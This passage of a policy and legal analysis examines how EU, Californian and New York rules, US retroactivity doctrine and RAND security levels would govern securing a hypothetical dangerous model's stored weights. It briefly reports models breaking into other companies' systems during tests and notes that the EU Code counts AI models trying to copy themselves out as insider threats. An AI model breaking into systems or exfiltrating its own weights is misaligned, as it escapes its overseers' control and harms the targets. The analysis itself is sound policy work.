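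An open-ended standard like this can be stricter than a deadline. When evaluators find in month 3 that Model M can help someone build a biological weapon, SL2 presumably stops being adequate. If the duty applies continuously, the developer is in breach from that day until the last site reaches SL3 in month 9. It may have been in breach since it began selling the model, because the weights were just as dangerous before anyone tested them. But a regulator is unlikely to punish a company for failing to upgrade its data centres immediately. It would have to decide how much time was reasonable, and the Act gives no figure.

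### Which models the Act covers

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, reads this to mean that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. If the developer never offers Model M in the EU, the Act does not require the developer to secure the weights, however dangerous the model is. If the developer starts selling access there in month 2, the duty already applies when the evaluators discover the danger in month 3.

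This boundary is less clear than it looks, because Article 55 also requires providers to deal with risks that stem from a model's development. Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the condition for systemic risk, which can happen during training. The limits of the Act began to matter in practice after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' systems during tests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, is investigating both companies, and notes that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

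A model can also come under the systemic-risk rules after its release. *Article 52* allows the European Commission to designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This matters most for a small, specialised model, which might be very good at designing pathogens but need too little computing power to trigger the presumption. The code's drafters also understood systemic risk to concern capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

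Suppose Model M is of this kind and the Commission designates it in month 5. The developer must then secure the weights adequately at once, because Article 52 contains no grace period. It can ask the Commission to reconsider, but not until month 11, and only for new reasons that have arisen since the designation. Because the duty starts with designation, its timing depends on when the Commission hears about the danger and how quickly it acts.

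### The one fixed date

Article 111 of the EU AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. This is the only calendar deadline in the Act that covers the weights of existing general-purpose models, and it depends on when the model went on the market, not on when anyone discovered that it was dangerous.

Suppose the developer of Model M stored its weights in May 2025 and began selling it in the EU in July. Evaluators discovered the danger in August 2025, and the last site reached SL3 in February 2026. The deadline under Article 111 would be August 2027 (month 27), so the developer could have left the weights under SL2 for 18 months beyond February 2026 and still met it. If the developer had begun selling the model a few weeks later, in August 2025, the duty would have applied from the first day of sale.

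In July 2025 the code's drafters gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. All three therefore fall under the later deadline of 2027, including Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic had activated ASL-3 two months earlier. The transition spared companies from having to meet new duties at once for products already on sale, although a thief can copy an older model as easily as a newer one.

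### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice gives more detail on what "adequate" means. Signing it is voluntary. Until a European technical standard exists, companies can rely on the Code to show that they comply with Article 55, and those that do not must convince the Commission that their own approach is adequate. The European Commission reports in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most relevant providers have signed.

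In Commitment 6 of the Code, signatories promise to protect their models well enough that the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release are acceptable. The promise applies "along the entire model lifecycle", until the weights are publicly available for download or securely deleted. A developer that takes Model M off the market in month 3 must therefore still protect every copy it keeps. This is the clearest European rule for weights in storage. However, the Code does not specify who has to have published the weights, so if a thief posted Model M online, the developer could argue that its duty had ended.

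The commitment also exempts any model less capable than at least one open-weight model, presumably because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one anyone can download. The exemption can start at any time, so if another company released a better open-weight model in month 5, Model M's developer could stop its upgrade halfway through. The Code does not explain how to compare models with different strengths. An open-weight model might write better software than Model M but know much less about pathogens, and a developer looking to save money would have a reason to compare them on software.

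### Who the protection must stop

Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to set a Security Goal naming the attackers that its security should stop, including insiders and "non-state external threats". The Code defines the second group as attackers comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. This is close to RAND's description of the criminal groups that SL3 should stop, so the Code comes close to setting SL3 as a minimum, although it does not name a security level.

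The Code's definition of insiders includes senior managers, senior researchers, industrial spies on the staff, and AI models that try to copy themselves out. This would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's decision to leave sophisticated insiders out of its ASL-3 standard, although the Code requires a goal that addresses insiders as a group and does not set how well protection must work against the most skilled of them.

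The goal must also take into account "at least the current and expected capabilities" of the signatory's models. The word "expected" is important for a model that proves dangerous late. Signatories must already estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest risk tier that any of them has reached, and describe in advance the security they would need at each tier. Their safety margins must allow for tests that miss some of what a model can do.

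If Model M's developer had forecast that its next model might pass the tier for biological weapons, it would have had good reason to store the weights at SL3 from month 0. If the danger was unforeseeable, the developer could have fully complied with the Code while storing a model capable of helping with a weapon at SL2 for three months. A company that forecasts honestly can therefore face criticism that a careless one would avoid. The AI Office can limit this problem because signatories must give it their frameworks, including the justification for each estimate.

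### Security in stages

Measure 6.2 allows signatories to stage their security "in line with the increase in model capabilities", so a developer does not have to build the strongest protections for its first small model. But this approach relies on security and capability rising together, which fails when a developer discovers late that a stored model is dangerous.

Read strictly, the measure never allowed the developer to keep Model M under SL2, since the model's capabilities required stronger security from month 0. The developer would reply that nobody can match security to a capability they have not found, and that the stages should follow test results. The developer's reading is more workable, but under it the time allowed for the upgrade starts only when the developer's own tests show a danger. Neither reading sets a deadline for finishing the upgrade.

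Measure 4.2 is the part of the Code that comes closest to requiring fast action. Signatories may continue to develop, sell or use a model, even internally, only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must first add protections and assess the risks again, and they may have to restrict sales or withdraw the model. A company that earns money from Model M, or relies on it for research, therefore has a strong reason to harden its sites quickly.

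The pressure is much weaker if the company can do without the model. It could stop all work on Model M in month 3 and leave copies under SL2 at several sites for six months. Commitment 6 would still require the company to protect those copies, but it would no longer have a financial reason to hurry.

### The security measures themselves

Appendix 4 of the Code lists the measures that signatories should take. If they depart from one, they must achieve the same objective another way. The measures that bear most directly on stored weights are:

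- a secure register of every device and location that holds a copy
- alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company does not manage
- strong encryption, with the keys held in dedicated hardware
- decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that does not persist
- a review of who is authorised to reach the weights at least every six months

The register is the most useful of these for a late upgrade, because a developer cannot harden or delete a copy it has lost track of. One forgotten disk would keep Model M's exposure window open after month 9. Signatories must also run background checks, limit how many people can access the weights directly, and install tools that detect suspicious activity on every network and device.

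Several of these measures would leave records that investigators could search later. But the appendix does not require signatories to keep logs of access to the weights for any fixed period, or to search old logs when a model turns out to be dangerous. The six-monthly review covers who currently has access to the weights, so it can miss a person who used their access in month 1 and left in month 2. The Code sets retention periods elsewhere, including ten years for documents such as test results and descriptions of the model's architecture. Its introductory passage on incidents also acknowledges that information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident.

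### What the developer must report

The Code sets some firm time limits, but most concern reporting to the AI Office. Before sale, signatories must submit a Model Report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable and how its security meets the goal. Measure 7.6 requires them to update the report "within a reasonable amount of time" after learning that this explanation has been seriously undermined. They must then send the update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally.

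The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most model tests, so a thorough update on Model M might take until month 4 or 5. A signatory must also update the reports on its most capable models every six months, except for models whose capabilities have not changed. Model M's have not, so its developer could try to rely on this exception, but it would still have to update the report because of what the tests revealed.

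| Month | Event | Duty under the Code | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer stores the weights | Protect them in line with current and expected capabilities | None; the duty is continuous |
| 2 | Sales begin in the EU | Give the AI Office a Model Report | By the start of sales; a short delay is possible if the developer sends an interim report |
| 3 | Evaluators find the danger | Update the report | A "reasonable" time |
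| 3 | The developer judges the risk unacceptable | Add protections before continuing to develop, sell or use the model | None for finishing the work |
| 9 | The last site reaches SL3 | Continue to protect every copy | Until deletion or publication |

The Code is more exact about theft. Under Measure 9.3, a signatory must send an initial report within five days of becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including the removal of weights. A reasonably likely suspicion of a breach is enough to trigger this duty. Under the Code's definition, removal includes unauthorised access to stored weights, even if nobody took them. The report must give the start and end dates of the incident, or the best estimates. The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

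These five days begin when the developer learns of the breach or suspects it. If someone copied Model M in month 1 and an engineer noticed traces of it in month 10, the report would be due five days after that discovery. If nobody looked for traces and the theft went unnoticed, no report would ever be due. Signatories must watch for incidents by reviewing press reports, police reports, social media and research papers, among other sources, but these are unlikely to reveal a theft by a spy, who has every reason to keep it secret.

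The drafters did set a deadline for one sort of late discovery. Developers can skip some testing and reporting for a model that is no riskier than an approved "safe reference model". If the reference model loses that status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. If a sister model had relied on Model M as its reference, the developer would have until month 9 to complete the sister model's assessment, but would have no such deadline for securing Model M itself. This suggests that drafters can set a period for catching up when a safety judgement no longer holds, although finishing tests and paperwork is far more predictable than rebuilding security at several data centres.

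### Enforcement in Europe

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, gain access to models, require measures to reduce risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026), a report from the German news agency dpa, gives the ceiling for inadequate security as €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher. The AI Office prefers to begin with informal technical discussions and uses these powers when discussions are not enough.

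The European Commission used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act within weeks of gaining them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August and adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and says one set of requests covered the protection of models against physical, human and AI-related risks. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, confirming that cybersecurity was among the subjects. Companies face fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

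The Commission's power to demand information could partly make up for the missing duty to look back. It can ask for whatever it needs to check compliance with Article 55, which should include the dates when each of Model M's sites reached SL3, and perhaps the access records for the months before. The Commission could also use its power to require risk-reducing measures to set a deadline for a particular company. In both cases, it first has to know that there is a problem.

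The recall power is of limited use here because recalling a model leaves its weights on the developer's disks. Virkkunen told dpa in an interview that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, but following that advice would also leave the weights in storage.

### California and New York

In the United States, states acted before Congress, with California passing the first law on frontier models, followed by New York and, in 2026, Illinois. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

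California requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published, but does not set the level of security. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. This gives legal force to the kind of promises companies make in voluntary policies. If Model M's developer promised in its framework to reach SL3 within six months of a dangerous test result, the state could enforce that deadline. If it promised only to act promptly, the state would have to argue over what "promptly" meant. The law therefore gives a cautious developer a reason to promise less. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

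When a company keeps a model internal, SB 53 has one advantage over the EU's rules. Its duties apply to those who train frontier models, whether or not they sell them, and the framework must address catastrophic risks from internal use. Model M would therefore fall under the law from month 0 if it was large enough, even if the company cancelled its release.

California's reporting duty is narrower than Europe's. Developers have 15 days after discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But theft of the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a criminal group copied Model M in month 1 and was still working out how to use it in month 10, the developer could know about the theft and have no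 duty to report it under this provision until someone was injured or killed.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it to follow California's approach closely, including the published framework, but developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The shorter limit helps the authorities respond to a theft that the developer has recognised, but doesn't give the developer any more reason to search for one.

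### Federal rules

No general federal statute sets a security level for stored weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. Export controls are poorly suited to this problem anyway. They restrict whom a developer may send its weights to, so they don't address a developer that stores Model M carelessly at home.

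Executive Order 14409 does not yet set a date either, because the government has not published the accompanying framework. Several bills are pending in Congress, including the FRONTIER Act, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the American AI Security Act. Any that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

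| Instrument | Binding? | Trigger | Hardening deadline | Duty to look back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, for systemic-risk models on the EU market | Classification as a systemic-risk model | None; protection must be "adequate" | None stated |
| EU AI Act, Article 111 | Yes | Sale before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027, whatever the danger | None |
| EU Code of Practice, security | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with Article 55 | Current and expected capabilities | None; staged with capabilities | None; no fixed period for keeping access logs |
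| EU Code of Practice, incidents | Voluntary, as above | Awareness or reasonable suspicion of a breach | None; the initial report is due in five days | Only to investigate a known incident |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Training a frontier model; main duties depend on revenue | Only what the developer's own framework promises | None; reports are due 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | Only what the developer's own framework promises | None; reports are due within 72 hours |

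## Can a law impose new duties on a model that already exists?

A deadline for securing stored weights would require a new law, and some dangerous models will already exist when it takes effect. Their developers will probably object that the law is retroactive. People use "retroactive" to describe three different demands, which courts treat very differently.

Suppose a new law takes effect in month 5 of Model M's history, two months after evaluators found the danger, and sets SL3 as the required protection level. Suppose also that no earlier law required more than SL2. The legislature could make any of these demands:

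| Demand | What the developer must do | Months it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Bring every copy up to SL3 by a set date | Month 5 onwards |
| Look-back | Search old access records and report what they show | Months 0 to 5, through work after month 5 |
| Back-dated fine | Pay for having stored the weights under SL2 | Months 0 to 5 |

### Punishment and continuing possession

The US Constitution bars Congress and the states from passing ex post facto laws, which punish people for acts that were lawful at the time or increase the punishment afterwards. A criminal penalty for having kept Model M under SL2 in month 1 would plainly violate this ban, but a penalty for still keeping it there in month 8 would not, even though the developer made the model before the law existed.

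The U.S. Supreme Court has long distinguished between punishing a past act and punishing conduct that continues after a law is passed. In *Chicago & Alton Railroad Company v. Tranbarger* (1915), a railway faced a penalty for not cutting water outlets through an embankment it had built years before Missouri required them. The Court upheld the penalty because the railway had kept the embankment in a forbidden state after the law passed. It applied the same reasoning in *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925). Sig Samuels had lawfully bought liquor and kept it at his home in Georgia. The state outlawed even private possession in 1917, and a deputy sheriff later seized his stock. The Court held that the law punished Samuels for continuing to possess the liquor, not for having acquired it.

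Storing weights is also a continuing act, so a hardening duty fits this pattern well. Samuels could have complied in an afternoon by emptying his bottles, whereas a developer that wants to keep its model may need months. That is a good reason to give the developer time, but a duty that covers only future storage doesn't punish past conduct.

Most AI laws use civil fines, and the ex post facto ban normally covers only criminal punishment. In *Ellingburg v. United States* (2026), a bank robber challenged an order to pay $7,567.25 in restitution under a statute that Congress had passed after his crime. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously agreed that the restitution was criminal punishment, because the statute called it a penalty and courts imposed it at sentencing. If a legislature labels and designs a sanction as civil, a challenger needs "the clearest proof" that it is punitive.

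Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, objected that this test lets a legislature escape the ban by choosing its labels. He suggested that it might permit a retroactive $10,000 fine for drinking coffee. He would extend the ban to civil fines that the government seeks for public offences, which would include a retroactive fine on Model M's developer. Two justices are far from a majority, but a legislature that relied on labelling a fine civil would be taking a risk.

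### When a statute counts as retroactive

The main American authority on applying civil laws retroactively is the Supreme Court's 1994 decision in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products*. Barbara Landgraf had been sexually harassed at work. While her appeal was pending, Congress allowed victims of such discrimination to claim damages for the first time. The Court refused to apply the new remedy to her case, although the harassment was already illegal when it happened.

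To decide whether a statute applies to past events, a court first checks whether Congress expressly said which events the statute covers. If Congress did, the court follows that instruction. Otherwise the court considers whether the statute would impair rights that a party had when it acted, increase its liability for past conduct, or impose new duties on completed transactions. If so, the court presumes that Congress did not intend that result. A statute is not retroactive merely because it upsets expectations based on the old law.

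The hardening duty passes easily because it requires the developer to act only after month 5. The back-dated fine increases liability for past conduct, so a court would not read it into a statute that didn't mention it. The same is true of a higher fine for an old offence. If the developer had broken its own published framework in month 1, California could seek the penalty that existed then, but a larger penalty enacted in month 5 would apply only if the statute clearly made it retroactive.

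A look-back duty is harder to classify. The developer could argue that an order to investigate months 0 to 5 is a new duty about past events. The government would reply that the developer does all the work after month 5, using records it still has, and that the duty attaches no penalty to how the developer stored the weights. I think the government has the stronger argument, and some precedent supports it. In *Smith v. Doe* (2003), which *Ellingburg* distinguished, the Court treated sex-offender registration as a civil duty, and that duty applied to people convicted before it existed. Congress also imposed something very close to a look-back duty in 1980, when the Superfund law on toxic waste gave owners of old sites 180 days to notify the government about them. The developer could not withhold its records on the ground that they might incriminate it, because American companies have no privilege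 against self-incrimination.

Congress can remove the doubt by writing the look-back period into the statute, but a regulator has less freedom. *Landgraf* cites a 1988 case in which a federal health department tried to recover money from hospitals under a cost limit it had adopted after paying them. The department lost because Congress had not authorised retroactive rules. An agency that sets the SL3 standard after month 5 would therefore need explicit authority to apply it to earlier months.

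According to the encyclopedia entry *Retroactivity of Legislation (Update)*, Congress and state legislatures may usually pass laws with retroactive effects if they make their intention clear. *Landgraf* lists legitimate reasons for doing so, including responding to emergencies and stopping people from evading a law just before it passes. The second reason matters for a look-back because a developer that expected the bill could delete its access logs in month 4.

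### How far due process protects a developer

Even a clearly worded retroactive civil law must satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976), coal companies objected to paying benefits to miners with black lung disease who had left the job before Congress created the duty. The Supreme Court upheld the scheme as a rational way to place the cost on companies that had profited from the miners' work. But it said it would "hesitate to approve" retrospective liability based on deterrence or blame, because the companies might not have known of the danger at the time and a law cannot deter past conduct.

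A back-dated fine on Model M's developer would have the same weak justifications, because it cannot improve security in month 1 and the developer did not yet know what the model could do. A charge for actual costs, such as tracing a stolen copy, is closer to what the Court approved. Lower courts have accepted a similar argument under the Superfund law, which makes companies pay to clean up waste even if they dumped it lawfully.

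There is a limit even on the costs a law can impose for past conduct, though nobody can state it precisely. *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998) concerned a 1992 law that charged former coal companies for the health care of retired miners. Eastern had moved its coal business into a subsidiary in 1965 and estimated its bill at $50 million to $100 million. Five justices ruled for the company. Four of them called the charge a taking of property, while Justice Kennedy rejected that reasoning and found a due process violation. The four dissenters also thought due process was the right test but would have upheld the law.

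Model M's developer has a much weaker case than Eastern did. The law would reach back five months instead of about three decades, and the developer still has the model and probably earns money from it. A company that had deleted every copy long before the law passed would have a better case, especially if it had to pay a large sum.

### Legal certainty in the European Union

EU courts reach similar results through two general principles. Legal certainty requires that people can know which rules apply to them, and the protection of legitimate expectations covers those who relied on what the authorities led them to believe. The EU's Court of Justice ordinarily applies new rules at once to the future effects of an existing situation, but it is stricter about rules that reach back to completed facts. Since *Racke* (1979), it has allowed a measure to take effect before its publication only exceptionally,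 when the purpose demands it and the measure respects legitimate expectations.

Storing Model M is a continuing situation, so a duty to harden it from month 5 raises little difficulty. A look-back duty is somewhat less certain, but it also governs future conduct if the developer must search and report after month 5. To object, the developer would need to show that an authority had given it reason to expect something else. The Court held in *Edeka* (1982), for example, that businesses cannot count on a policy staying the same when the authorities are free to change it.

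In *Mulder* (1988), a Dutch dairy farmer had accepted a payment from the European Community to stop supplying milk for five years. When he wanted to start again, a new quota system based on recent production left him with no quota. The Court ruled for him because the Community had encouraged him to stop. Model M's developer would be in a comparable position if the AI Office had assured it in writing that SL2 was sufficient until a certain date. The AI Office's silence after it read the developer's framework would be much weaker evidence. Even if the claim succeeded, the developer would probably get only a transition period like the one in Article 111 of the AI Act, not a permanent right to use weak security.

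EU law limits retroactivity most strictly for fines. Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids criminal penalties for conduct that was not an offence at the time, and penalties heavier than those that then applied. The Court considers a sanction's nature and severity as well as its label, so the AI Act's turnover-based fines could well count as criminal. This rule might already matter, because the Commission gained its power to fine a year after the duty to protect weights began. The Commission would be legally safest if it fined only failures that continued after it gained that power.

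### Would an order to delete the weights require compensation?

Unlike a hardening order, a deletion order destroys the developer's model. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and the developer would argue that deletion is such a taking.

*Miller v. Schoene* (1928) is the government's most useful precedent. Cedar rust is a fungus that passes between red cedars and apple trees, harming the apples but not the cedars. Virginia's state entomologist ordered the Millers to cut down a large number of ornamental cedars to protect nearby orchards. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order, although the owners received nothing for the trees or for the fall in the value of their land. They got $100 for removal and could keep the wood.

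Justice Stone reasoned that Virginia had to choose between two kinds of property, and that doing nothing would also have been a choice, in favour of the cedars. Fischel (2004), in *The Law and Economics of Cedar-Apple Rust*, notes that many scholars have read this as the end of the distinction between public and private. Similarly, a government that leaves Model M's weights under SL2 places a risk on the people whom a thief might harm. Like the Millers, the developer may have done nothing wrong. *Samuels* also supports the government's position. The Court allowed Georgia to destroy the liquor without payment and noted that people who stored liquor had long known that the state might outlaw it. AI developers who have published policies on dangerous capabilities can hardly claim that new duties are a complete surprise either.

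The developer's best reply starts by distinguishing the facts of *Miller*. Cutting down the cedars was the only practicable way to control the disease, and the Court stressed that the choice was unavoidable. Weights can be moved to an isolated network, which removes most of the danger and keeps the asset. The cedars were also infected and close to orchards, whereas Model M harms nobody while it is stored securely. An earlier decision quoted in *Samuels* distinguished removing a nuisance from cases in which "unoffending property is taken away from an innocent owner". A model that writes good software as well as dangerous biology is arguably at least partly unoffending.

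Later cases strengthen this reply. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a state whose regulation removes all the value of a piece of land must normally pay the owner, unless the state's existing property or nuisance law already forbade the use. A legislature's statement that it was preventing harm was not enough to avoid payment. But the Court also said that owners of personal property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that the government must pay when it physically takes personal property, in that case part of a raisin crop.

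A deletion order seems more like *Miller* than *Horne*, because the government would get nothing for itself. I expect courts would uphold it without compensation if isolation had failed or the developer refused to isolate the weights. If the developer had offered a secure isolated copy and the government insisted on deletion anyway, the outcome would be much less certain. An order to hand the weights to a government laboratory would look a lot like *Horne*. EU law tends toward the same result as *Miller*. In *Booker Aquaculture* (2003), the Court of Justice accepted the destruction of diseased farmed fish without compensation, though the Charter requires fair compensation when the state deprives someone of property.

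Unlike most other orders, a deletion order also can't be reversed once it is carried out. Virginia let cedar owners appeal to a court before they had to cut down their trees. Samuels had no hearing before the seizure, but he could sue to stop the destruction. A sensible statute would order isolation immediately but allow deletion only after the developer had a chance to argue its case in court.

### The nuclear backfit rule

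American regulators have dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power for decades. A plant may operate for 40 years or more, and in that time engineers learn of dangers nobody knew about when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved it. The NRC can then require a backfit, which is a change to an existing plant, or to the way its owner runs it, because of a new rule or a new interpretation of an old one. According to NRC guidance, backfits may be necessary for security as well as safety.

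*Backfitting* (10 CFR 50.109) normally requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to show, before requiring a backfit, that the change would substantially increase overall protection and that this increase would justify the direct and indirect costs for the plant. The analysis considers matters such as the cost of downtime, the change in risk to the public, and whether added complexity could make the plant less safe.

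The NRC does not have to make this case in three situations:

- the plant does not comply with its licence, the NRC's rules or the owner's written commitments
- the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public
- the NRC is defining or redefining what level of protection is adequate

The NRC must require any backfit that is necessary for adequate protection. In an emergency it can order the change first and write its justification afterwards. Cost can influence how the owner reaches adequate protection, and the owner can ordinarily choose among the methods that work, but the owner must reach it regardless of cost.

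In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of the rule because it could have let the NRC weigh costs when deciding what adequate protection required. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988 to exclude costs from that decision, and the court upheld the new version.

The 2011 Fukushima accident led to decisions of both kinds. In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of power after an extreme natural event. Because it treated this as necessary for adequate protection, it did not have to show that the benefits exceeded the costs. It later considered requiring filters on the vents of certain reactors, but dropped the idea in 2015 after its staff concluded that the extra safety would be too small to justify a new requirement.

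For Model M, a legislature could define SL3 as adequate security for any model that can help an amateur build a biological weapon. The finding in month 3 would trigger the duty whatever the cost, and the developer could choose to harden its sites, isolate the weights or delete them. If the regulator wanted SL4 as an extra margin, it would have to show that the added protection was substantial and worth the money. This would give developers some protection against repeated upgrades without letting them contest the minimum because of its cost.

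The two cases differ in several ways. The backfit rule protects owners who built a plant to a design that the NRC had approved. Nobody approved Model M's storage in month 0, so its developer has a weaker claim to protection, but a regulator also has no licence, inspection record or agreed baseline to work from. The cost-benefit part of the rule would be hard to apply too. Nuclear engineers can estimate how much a new pump reduces the chance of an accident, but nobody has comparable figures for how much SL4 reduces the chance of theft. Finally, a backfit can prevent a plant's first accident, whereas someone may have copied Model M before its security is upgraded.

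The nuclear rule may change. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a 553-page proposal of July 2026 to rewrite much of the surrounding framework. The NRC hopes to finish the rewrite around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. gHale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, reports that the changes would cover existing plants as well as new applicants.

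### Which demands could Model M's developer resist?

Model M's developer would have little chance of successfully challenging a duty to bring every copy up to SL3 from month 5. Both American and EU law would treat the duty as governing future conduct, and the legislature could fine the developer for each day it missed a reasonable deadline. The look-back duty to search past records is nearly as likely to survive a challenge if the statute specifies the period to search and covers only records that still exist. The developer could not produce logs it had lawfully deleted in month 2, and penalizing it for deleting them would be as retroactive as fining it for having kept the model at SL2 before the law required SL3.

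A criminal penalty for the months under SL2 would be unconstitutional in the United States and would violate the Charter in the EU. A civil fine might survive in the United States if Congress explicitly made it retroactive, but it would invite a due process challenge. It would also undermine the look-back, because a company that expects to be fined for what it finds in its old logs has good reason not to search them thoroughly.

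## How quickly can stored weights be secured, and what deadline could a law set?

A hardening duty that starts in month 5 would probably survive a court challenge, but the legislature would still have to say how long the developer has to comply. The best public estimate for reaching SL3 is six to 12 months. For SL5, the people drafting the standard are aiming for 2028 or 2029. But some of the most useful steps take only days, and a single deadline would let a developer delay those too.

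### RAND's estimate for SL3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) is much closer to a checklist than the 2024 report that defined the levels. It contains 262 security controls, each a single requirement, such as having a second person approve a sensitive action. RAND adapted them from SP 800-53, a catalogue that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains for American federal agencies. Together the controls address 31 highly feasible ways of stealing weights.

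A list of 262 controls is long but not unusual. NIST's baselines have 287 controls for federal systems whose failure would do serious harm and 370 for those whose failure could be catastrophic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting from the 370-control baseline until a standard for AI data centres exists, and recording where AI chips and their networks need something different.

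RAND designed the controls so that a developer could introduce them in stages within six to 12 months, but that range is a target, not a record of how long developers have taken. Anthropic took seven months from plan to activation, which is a poor guide because it already had many of the controls and did not cover the threat from sophisticated insiders. A developer starting from SL2 has more work to do on that threat. Much of its time will probably go on changing how people work, because researchers who are used to copying weights onto their own machines need new tools before the developer can remove the old ones.

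For Model M, RAND's range implies that the last site would reach SL3 between month 9 and month 15. The example has assumed the fastest case, month 9. A legal limit of six months after discovery would require every developer to match that pace, while a 12-month limit would let a developer able to finish in six months take twice as long.

The order of the work matters as much as its length. In RAND's 2024 report, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues put two measures near the top of their list: gathering all copies onto a few monitored systems and cutting the number of people with access. RAND (2026) treats weights as easier to centralise than know-how, since a company can confine a file to a few machines but not what its researchers remember. Encryption and RAND's role-based controls on who may read the weights should also come early. Hardened access software, an insider-threat programme and attack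 exercises by outside testers take longer.

### Why SL5 takes years

Reaching SL5 would take more than the 43 controls, in ten families, that Thiergart and colleagues list. Their first draft covers only the work that has to begin years ahead, and a developer would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. The short list therefore doesn't mean that SL5 is easier to reach than SL3. Thiergart and colleagues assume attackers equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation.

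Buildings cause part of the delay. Any machine that can reach the protected information has to be in a zone built to the US government's standards for rooms where it handles secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, and staff enter through interlocking doors. Because computers give off faint radio signals that a spy can record, builders have to shield the whole zone and filter its power supply. The racks that process weights need further shielding that weakens a signal by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. Adding all this to a working data centre would be very disruptive, and few commercial sites are likely to have it already. The Foundation for American Innovation found that current data centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against this kind of spying outside classified settings.

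Securing chips takes even longer, because designers have to include the security features before they send the final plans to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that refuse access to their memory even when an attacker controls the computer around them. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, that protection depends partly on the main processor, and commercial suppliers don't claim to resist physical attacks. A developer that discovers a danger in month 3 cannot change the chips it bought a year earlier. It could restrict them to programs it has proved cannot leak the weights, but that is harder to build.

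More time may not solve the problem of staff vetting. Under the draft, only people at the highest of five sensitivity levels may enter the protected zone without an escort, and two must be present at all times. A private employer can ask applicants to fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the government's and interview people who know them, but it can use only sources that the law opens to private companies. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely it can monitor staff afterwards. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough against a state.

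The task force behind the draft wants American laboratories to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's description of the same project, gives three to six months. Both figures assume that the developer has already built the rooms, ordered the chips and vetted the staff. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such capabilities "cannot be retrofitted on short notice". The Institute for Security and Technology expects that, on the present course, AI will be able to automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5. The draft is mainly meant to protect models with that ability.

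RAND is more optimistic about sites that only run finished models. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that use devices that let data travel in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical parts behave as designed. RAND thinks these facilities could be built today with proven technology. They would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so they would suit an intelligence agency much better than a consumer chatbot. RAND advises beginning detailed design and prototyping, so no such site could take in Model M unless somebody had started building it well before month 3.

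### The first two weeks

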